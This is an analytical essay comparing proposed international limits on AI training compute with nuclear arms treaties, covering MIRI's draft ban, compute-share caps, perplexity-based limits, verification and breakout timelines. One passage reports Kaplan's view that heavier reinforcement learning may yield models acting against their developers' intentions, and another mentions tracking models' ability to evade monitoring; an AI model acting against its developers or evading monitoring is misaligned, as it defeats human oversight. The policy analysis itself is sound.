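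Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a new agreement. Those discussions seem to have made no progress. After the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

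Any build-up would probably begin by using the spare room that New START left on existing weapons. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said in July that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads, but had confirmed that it was ready to return stored warheads to service quickly and to re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). Gatilov is not a neutral source, but American officials cited the same options in 2002 and 2010 as a reason for wanting flexibility.

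Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. But Trump said that morning that he had asked China to stop building, and China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. He called that "a hard thing" to do.

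Adding China brings back the problem of unequal forces and makes it worse. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling near the larger figures would let China build thousands more warheads, while a freeze would hold it to about an eighth of either country's stockpile.

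Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, nevertheless favours a freeze as a first step. He wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to stop enlarging their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. His proposal resembles the Interim Agreement of 1972 more than SALT II or START I, because it would accept unequal numbers and set no sublimits by type of weapon. Putin's offer would not have restored sublimits either, because New START had none.

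## Which limits on AI computing have been proposed

New START limited totals but not the size of each missile. Most proposals for AI computing instead limit the size of a single training run and allow any number of runs below that limit. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an early treaty of this kind in 2023. Its main provision, which they called a "global compute cap", would have banned only AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, without limiting the world's total computing power.

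### Measuring a training run

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips do by the trillion. To estimate the total, multiply four figures:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

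Analysts usually convert other chips into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the yardstick. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, or about 10^15 at 50 percent utilisation. The table shows how long three clusters would need at that rate.

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
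| 10^23 FLOP | 10 weeks | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 3 years | 12 days |

The largest known runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly two months on 100,000 H100s.

These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An H100, for example, does half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it needs twice as long. But an inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can calculate an upper bound on the computing done by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout.

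### A draft ban above 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes detailed run limits. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could well cause human extinction. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

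| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | only in monitored facilities |

Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, for instance to make it better at solving problems.

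Under *Article IV* of the draft, a government would seek approval for each run by reporting it to a new international agency and providing the training code, an estimate of the FLOP and supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend this deadline. It could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. With a two-thirds vote of the coalition's Executive Council, it could also allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

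Every number in the table is a size limit. A country could carry out any number of runs under 10^24 FLOP and keep any number of chips in monitored facilities. The agency could in effect ration runs by refusing to approve them, but the draft doesn't set a total.

According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, it would be ideal to limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers can only measure a model's abilities after they have trained it, which may be too late. They can estimate the FLOP before they start, so they are unlikely to exceed a limit by accident, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

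MIRI admits that the level of 10^24 FLOP is a guess, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's skill at predicting text will improve with more training compute, but those predictions don't show when a model becomes dangerous, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10^24 at the start. This is also why the draft restricts research on algorithms. The researchers chose a low number because of the uncertainty, which they compare to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do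 is brake.

MIRI set the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. The limit of 16 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, follows from the ban on larger runs. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and someone might notice in that time. The chip limit fits the other thresholds less well, because the same cluster could pass the reporting threshold in a week and the post-training limit in ten weeks, although the largest models might not fit in its memory. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters this small.

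One objection is that all these limits are far below the compute used to train models that people already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10^24. The largest training runs of 2025 used some 500 times the 10^24 limit. If runs of that size have caused no catastrophe, a ban at 10^24 appears to give up a great deal for little gain in safety.

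MIRI's proposed ban would apply to future models. Existing models would remain legal, however large, and their owners could continue to post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. The researchers agreed that 2025 models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but they thought some dangerous abilities might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models helping novices make biological or chemical weapons.

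This is a good argument for stopping early, but not for choosing 10^24 in particular. The same caution could justify 10^23 or 10^25, since no evidence ties any of these numbers to a particular danger. The argument also depends on existing models being safe to keep, a condition that was easier to meet in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once developers have trained a model that can do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive inspection.

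The notes to *Article IV* cite START's limits on warheads and delivery vehicles as a precedent. The comparison is loose because START limits totals, while Article IV limits the size of each run. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a closer match. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but they could conduct any number of smaller ones. The notes also mention the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 for its list of ships to scrap. That treaty used both kinds of limit, capping the tonnage of each battleship and the total tonnage of each navy's battleships.

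### Ceilings on total computing

Proposals to cap the total computing power of a country or company are less common. One of the clearest examples was the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have limited most countries to importing roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies, but it set no ceiling for the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before exporters had to comply.

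Scher and colleagues considered a far stricter measure, taking existing chips and the factories that supply them out of service. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep using current AI models, accepting that a government could break out of the agreement sooner.

Limits on a company's computing came up again in 2026 in a debate over "pacing the frontier". That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies used the phrase in an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

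*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November, is the proposal nearest to a compute budget. It would limit each company to using 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development, which covers training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms, and similar work. The paper's example company uses 64 percent for this, so it would have to move the difference to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. They do not think this would be enough, and want governments to use the year to put a more lasting policy in place.

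This is a sublimit without a ceiling above it. If R is the compute a company uses for capabilities research and T is its total, the rule is:

R ≤ 0.15 × T

Nothing limits T, the company's total computing power, so a company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 of them for capabilities research, or 300,000 if it bought another million. With a percentage limit, negotiators don't have to agree on one number for companies of very different sizes, but the largest company keeps its lead.

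The cap also does not limit the size of a run. At 50 percent utilisation, 150,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, a thousand times the maximum in MIRI's draft.

A cap on one kind of work also needs a counting rule to decide what belongs to that kind. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition, so that a company can use its remaining compute for safety research and for customers. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly leaving something out does more harm than wrongly including it. SALT II's counting rule likewise treated doubtful missiles as MIRVed.

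On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen describe how to check the figures. Each company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs into categories and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify it. They believe that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent.

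One alternative is to restrict which models a company may use instead of how much compute. Under a "deployment lag" of six months, for example, a company could do AI research only with models at least six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect over the long term.

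### Thresholds that trigger duties

Existing laws also set thresholds for training compute, but a developer that crosses one takes on extra duties rather than breaking a limit.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers above that threshold must report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

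Both laws seem to have survived political pressure, which came in Europe from a plan to simplify regulation and in the United States from an executive order by Trump against state AI laws. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and in November Dean and Larsen suggested that companies include their compute disclosures in the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

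A reader warned MIRI that its limit of 10^24 might look extreme beside these laws, because it is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The difference is larger than this comparison suggests, because duties under MIRI's draft begin at 10^22, a thousandth of the European figure and a ten-thousandth of the Californian one. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility, and one of MIRI's researchers replied that the institute had looked mainly at safety.

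Another reader thought the limit should depend mainly on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for a superintelligence, a single H100 could do that much computing in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent it.

### Limiting capability instead

A limit set in FLOP becomes looser as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computation produces a better model. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

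Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss L is the average of −ln p over a long test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e^L. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. If the probability rises to one third, the perplexity falls to 3. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

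On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people (quoted in Downes, 2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Unlike SALT II's ceiling, which tightened, these limits would loosen as safety methods improved.

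Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not give a number for it, say who would check compliance, or set a penalty. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That was a fair description of it in November, though a government or a group of companies could supply the missing parts.

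Perplexity has two advantages over FLOP. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thought it a much better basis for pacing than compute, because much of recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. The second advantage is that developers can forecast it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss helps to predict how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. This partly answers MIRI's objection that nobody can measure ability in advance, at least if the developer is honest about its forecasts.

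The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. According to the blog's interpretation of OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same perplexity, despite being nearly three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

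Kaplan (2026) replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first concerns reinforcement learning, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

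Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of this, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would score badly on ordinary English because ordinary English contains the letter, so it might stay within a limit that a less capable model would break.

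His third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In 1969, Gerard Smith predicted a similar shift of effort in the arms race. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds a concern from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better ways of training models.

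According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the score. A treaty or joint commitment would need a counting rule for these differences.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking overall capability would close the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3, but developers can measure it only once the model exists, which is the difficulty that led MIRI to choose FLOP.

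Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged that it would do some good, though less than other pacing proposals, and they would include a perplexity limit in a wider set of controls.

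## Combining a total compute budget with limits on the largest runs

If a treaty limits only the size of each training run, a developer can still carry out any number of runs, and if it limits only total computing, the developer can put all of it into one run. SALT II closed a similar gap by placing sublimits inside its total and adding size limits. The hypothetical treaty below does the same for AI computing, and its numbers only show how the parts fit together.

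### An invented treaty

Suppose each party may operate 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put a chip of this class at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would perform this much computing in a year:

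100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

In units of 10^25 FLOP, the year's total is 125. The treaty sets four limits for each party:

- no more than 125 units of AI computing of all kinds in a year
- within the 125, no more than 50 units of training, including experiments and the production of training data
- within the 50, no more than 20 units of large runs, meaning runs above 1 unit
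- no single run above 5 units

Let r be the size of any one run, L the total for large runs, E all other training and experiments, and U the computing that goes into running finished models, which engineers call inference. Then:

- r ≤ 5
- L ≤ 20
- L + E ≤ 50
- L + E + U ≤ 125

The last three limits are nested. The first is a size limit that would have allowed GPT-4 but not GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates of 2.1 units for GPT-4 and 6.6 for GPT-5. The largest known runs of 2025 took about 50 units. A party using all 100,000 chips could finish a 5-unit run in 15 days.

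| Party | Large runs | Other training | Inference | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (four runs of 5) | 30 | 75 | 125 | complies |
| B | 3 (two runs of 1.5) | 12 | 110 | 125 | complies |
| C | 25 (five runs of 5) | 15 | 60 | 100 | breaks only the ceiling on large runs |
| D | 8 (one run of 8) | 22 | 60 | 90 | breaks only the size limit |
| E | 10 (two runs of 5) | 45 | 50 | 105 | breaks only the ceiling on training |

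Party A is trying to build the best models it can, while Party B mostly serves customers. Both use their full allowance. Party C has 25 units left under the outer ceiling but can't use them for a fifth run of 5 units. It could comply by reducing its five runs to 4 units each.

### What each limit controls

The outer ceiling restricts how much AI a party can run. Rahman's formula for training counts six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the figure for inference at about a third of that. A model that uses 200 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second continuously, Party A's 75 units of inference would support about 1.2 million copies, and Party B's 110 units about 1.7 million. The real numbers would be lower because models also have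 to read their instructions and documents. The three inner limits would not restrict the number of copies.

The number of copies matters more than it did a few years ago. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in existing laws ignore inference, although developers can now get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In Ansari's example, a developer doing this might need only 10^24 FLOP of training for an ability that would otherwise take 10^26.

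A ceiling in FLOP is an imperfect way to limit copies, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Inference depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so a treaty to limit copies would have to count those as well.

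The ceiling on training also covers experiments, which are how developers find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) projects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take about 10^24 FLOP. Party A's 30 units for other training would be enough for 300 experiments of that size, and the full ceiling of 50 units would allow at most 500. Each experiment would be far below the size limit. Capping the hardware available to each experiment would also slow research, but researchers could partly offset this by running their machines for longer.

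The ceiling on large runs restricts the number of frontier models. It allows four runs at the maximum size, while the training ceiling alone would allow ten. The size limit restricts how capable any single model can be, at least for a given quality of algorithms and data, but not how many such models a party trains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. At 40 percent utilisation, the developer could complete nearly 600 in a year, each under the size limit.

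### How developers divide their compute

Final training runs use a surprisingly small share of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the runs that produced released models with the developer's total spending on research and development compute.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
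| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video models.

OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. If final runs still took 9.6 percent of the research half, they made up about 5 percent of the total. A party with 125 units that divided them the same way would use about 62 for research, including about 6 for final runs.

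It would have to cut its research by a fifth to meet the training ceiling of 50, but its large runs would use only 6 of the 20 units allowed. These shares measure spending, and final runs perform more operations per dollar than experiments because they use their chips more efficiently. Even if adjusting for this doubled the 6 units to 12, the ceiling of 20 wouldn't restrict large runs. SALT II's sublimits didn't restrict anything either on the day the treaty was signed. To reduce the number of large runs, negotiators would need a ceiling closer to 5 than to 20, and they would need each party's figures before choosing it.

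The existing proposal closest to this design comes from Lifland and colleagues, though it uses floors where the invented treaty uses ceilings. Each company would have to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and, eventually, 25 percent on safety research. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. For a company with 125 units of compute, the three shares would be about 88, 31 and 6 units.

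Because safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart, the proposal would have companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could then use. The minimum safety share would start at 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

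The floors add up to 95 percent, so they leave little freedom to mix. The invented treaty leaves much more, because a party could use all 125 units for inference or leave chips idle. A country that wanted to be sure its rival wasn't racing ahead might prefer the floors, while one that expected its needs to change would probably prefer the ceilings.

It also matters whether the limits apply to companies or countries. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Limits on those companies alone would miss the larger part, which includes compute used by cloud customers and by the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Limits on countries would cover that part, but each government would then have to divide its allowance among its companies.

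### Silos last and runs do not

A missile silo stays in place for decades and does one job. A large data centre is similarly hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of one in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment. The biggest sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The outer ceiling could therefore work much like a limit on silos, with inspectors counting buildings and chips.

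The inner limits apply to how chips are used, which an operator can change in hours. The same chips could serve customers on Monday and train a model on Tuesday. Nothing in the missile treaties was as flexible. The closest case was removing warheads from missiles, which a government could reverse, but only with months of work on one missile after another.

The outer ceiling also determines how quickly a party could break the other limits, so it matters more than it first appears. The table shows how long a run of 50 units, the size of the largest run in 2025, would take at 40 percent utilisation.

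| Chips available | Time for a 50-unit run |
|---|---|
| 81,000 (Huawei's Horinger site) | 6 months |
| 100,000 (the invented treaty) | 5 months |
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site) | 10 days |

With 100,000 chips per party, other governments would have five months to notice an illegal run and respond, which is short for diplomacy but long enough to inspect a building. With a limit on the size of runs but not on total compute, they might have a week or two. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers whether governments could deter such a breakout by threatening to destroy the data centres involved, and warns that a delay of even days could be fatal.

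Opinions differ on how well outsiders could check what chips are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could verify the amount and allocation of computing now or in the near future, but Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes the work on verifying chip use as early-stage research. Chips could report on their own use, but the inspected government would own them and might tamper with them. Inspectors could instead repeat a small part of the declared work on other machines and compare the results.

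Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen already have some basis in commercial technology, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. A treaty between major powers would have to constrain such states, so its sublimits would probably be less reliable than its limit on total compute.

### Split, continued and copied models

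Party D broke the size limit with a run of 8 units. It might try to comply by stopping halfway, saving the model and calling the second half a new run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies a similar weakness in limits built into individual chips: a developer could avoid them by dividing a large run into small tasks. The counting rule would have to add up all the compute used to train a model, across all years. Otherwise a developer could add another 5 units to the same model each January.

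The yearly ceilings need a different rule. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 units and then makes five versions of it, adding 1 unit to each. Each version took 5 units in total, which the size limit allows. Adding those five totals gives 25 units, which would break the ceiling on large runs, but the developer used only 9 units. It makes more sense to include a model's entire training history when applying the size limit, and to count each operation once for the yearly ceilings. Denain and Wu likewise count a shared base model only once when they total a company's training.

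Ansari lists other ways to reach frontier abilities without a new large run, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and growing a small model into a larger one. A rule based on a model's history covers these if the developer keeps honest records and made the earlier models itself. It works less well when the developer starts from a model that someone else trained and released for anyone to download.

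Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a better "teacher" model, is harder to count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a copy of a 5-unit model would take 0.15 units, so it would not count as a large run. The teacher may also belong to another company. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

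A treaty could count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, but a developer that copies a rival's model may not know how much compute went into it. But distillation mostly spreads existing abilities, so a treaty that kept the best teacher under 5 units would still restrain the best student, even if it no longer limited the number of good students. The size limit should therefore hold up better against distillation than the ceiling on large runs.

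Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from use, because most of the compute goes into the model's attempts at a task, which look like ordinary inference. Developers can also use it in place of a larger first stage of training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that GPT-5 needed less training compute in total than GPT-4.5. A size limit on the first stage alone would not cover improvements made through reinforcement learning, so the invented treaty counts an attempt as training whenever its output is used to train a model.

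That rule leaves a gap if another company produces the output. Lifland and colleagues note that a developer could have a customer generate training data and send it back, or could train on records of how its customers use its models. They would have companies promise to do neither, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch any that broke the promise. A company could also produce a large stock of data before the limits took effect.

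### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would loosen a fixed limit in FLOP, but how fast is uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in explaining its choice of limit. The table shows what a 5-unit run would be worth in units of the treaty's first year, and how low the size limit would have to go to keep models at the same level.

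| Yearly gain | 5 units after one year | 5 units after two years | Limit needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 3 times | 15 | 45 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 50 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 50 times | 250 | 12,500 | 0.002 |

If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a developer that obeyed the size limit could match the largest run of 2025 after one year. Countries that are behind may progress faster, since they can copy what already works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates their progress at about 20 times a year, with a range from 2 to 200. SALT II had a smaller version of this problem, because it limited the size of missiles while their accuracy improved.

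A treaty that prevented larger training runs might slow progress. Epoch AI suggests that a large part of the measured gain comes from better data, some of it produced by stronger models, and from algorithms that help more as runs get bigger. Under such a treaty, developers would lose some of both advantages. In one comparison, switching from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. But those experiments were tiny next to a modern run, so relying on them would be risky. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping the part that comes from algorithms.

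Negotiators could write reductions into the treaty from the beginning, as SALT II did for its overall total. They would have to choose the pace without knowing whether the true factor is 2 or 50, and a schedule that was right at the start could be badly wrong by the second year. A lower limit is also harder to enforce. A cluster of 800 chips could finish a run of 0.05 units in 18 days, so inspectors would have to find and watch much smaller sites. This is the main reason to include a ceiling on experiments, which slows the research that loosens the size limit.

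### Counting a cluster by what it can run

A rule like SALT II's for MIRVed missile types would count a group of chips by the largest run it could carry out, whatever its owner was using it for.

Scher describes hardware that would make such a rule possible. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, which requires very fast connections between them. Serving a model to customers requires much less traffic between groups. Engineers could therefore limit the connections between groups so that each group, of perhaps 64 chips, could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

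With rules like these, a government could meet all four limits by the way it built its data centres:

| Kind of cluster | Chips | Most computing in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four large clusters of 4,000 chips | 16,000 | 20 units, or 5 per cluster |
| Thirty research clusters of 800 chips | 24,000 | 30 units, or 1 per cluster |
| Small groups with restricted connections | 60,000 | 75 units |

The result is Party A's mix. Inspectors could check chips and cables without examining any software, as long as the clusters stayed separate and no run lasted more than a year. Some drafts already limit the speed of a cluster. Two of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban any cluster above 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s.

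This simplicity would slow developers down, because a 5-unit run would take a year on 4,000 chips, compared with 15 days on all 100,000. Developers would also lose some freedom to mix. A training cluster can serve customers, so Party B's mix would still be possible, but developers could not use the restricted chips for a training run. The Interim Agreement of 1972 also allowed exchanges in only one direction.

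Such a rule would reward restraint, unlike SALT II's. A company that gave up the ability to train on some of its chips could use those chips to serve customers without counting them as training.

It is uncertain whether the restrictions would work. Scher leaves open how large the groups should be and how slow the connections, and asks whether better methods of distributed training would defeat the approach. Developers can spread training over many small sites, so Rahman recommends that registration rules count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Developers could also use the restricted chips to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, since generating them is mostly inference. An engineer can rewire a data centre far faster than a government can convert a missile silo, so the restrictions would need frequent inspections.

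### Who would want freedom to mix

The United States and China have not negotiated limits of this kind, so what they would want can only be inferred from their strengths. According to customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Applying those shares to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives about 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

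An equal total of 14 million would hold the United States at its current capacity and let China grow sevenfold, if China could get the chips. Setting the total at 2 million for both would require no cuts from China but would require the United States to give up six-sevenths of its capacity. The United States would probably ask for a high total or an unequal one, and China for a low one.

The parties would argue over how many chips each of them has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the leading chips, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. To declare its holdings honestly, Beijing would have to admit to having many chips that American law forbade it to have.

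China's greatest strength is building capable models with less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, yet Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in stricter controls, but its view is probably close to what American negotiators would argue.

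Washington would therefore have reason to demand strict rules for distillation and freedom to use its large stock of chips as it chose, while Beijing would have reason to demand a low limit on the largest runs and freedom to choose its methods. Each could say that its own proposal applied equally to both countries, and each could answer the other's proposal as Akhromeyev did in 1987, by saying that in practice the limit would constrain only one of them.

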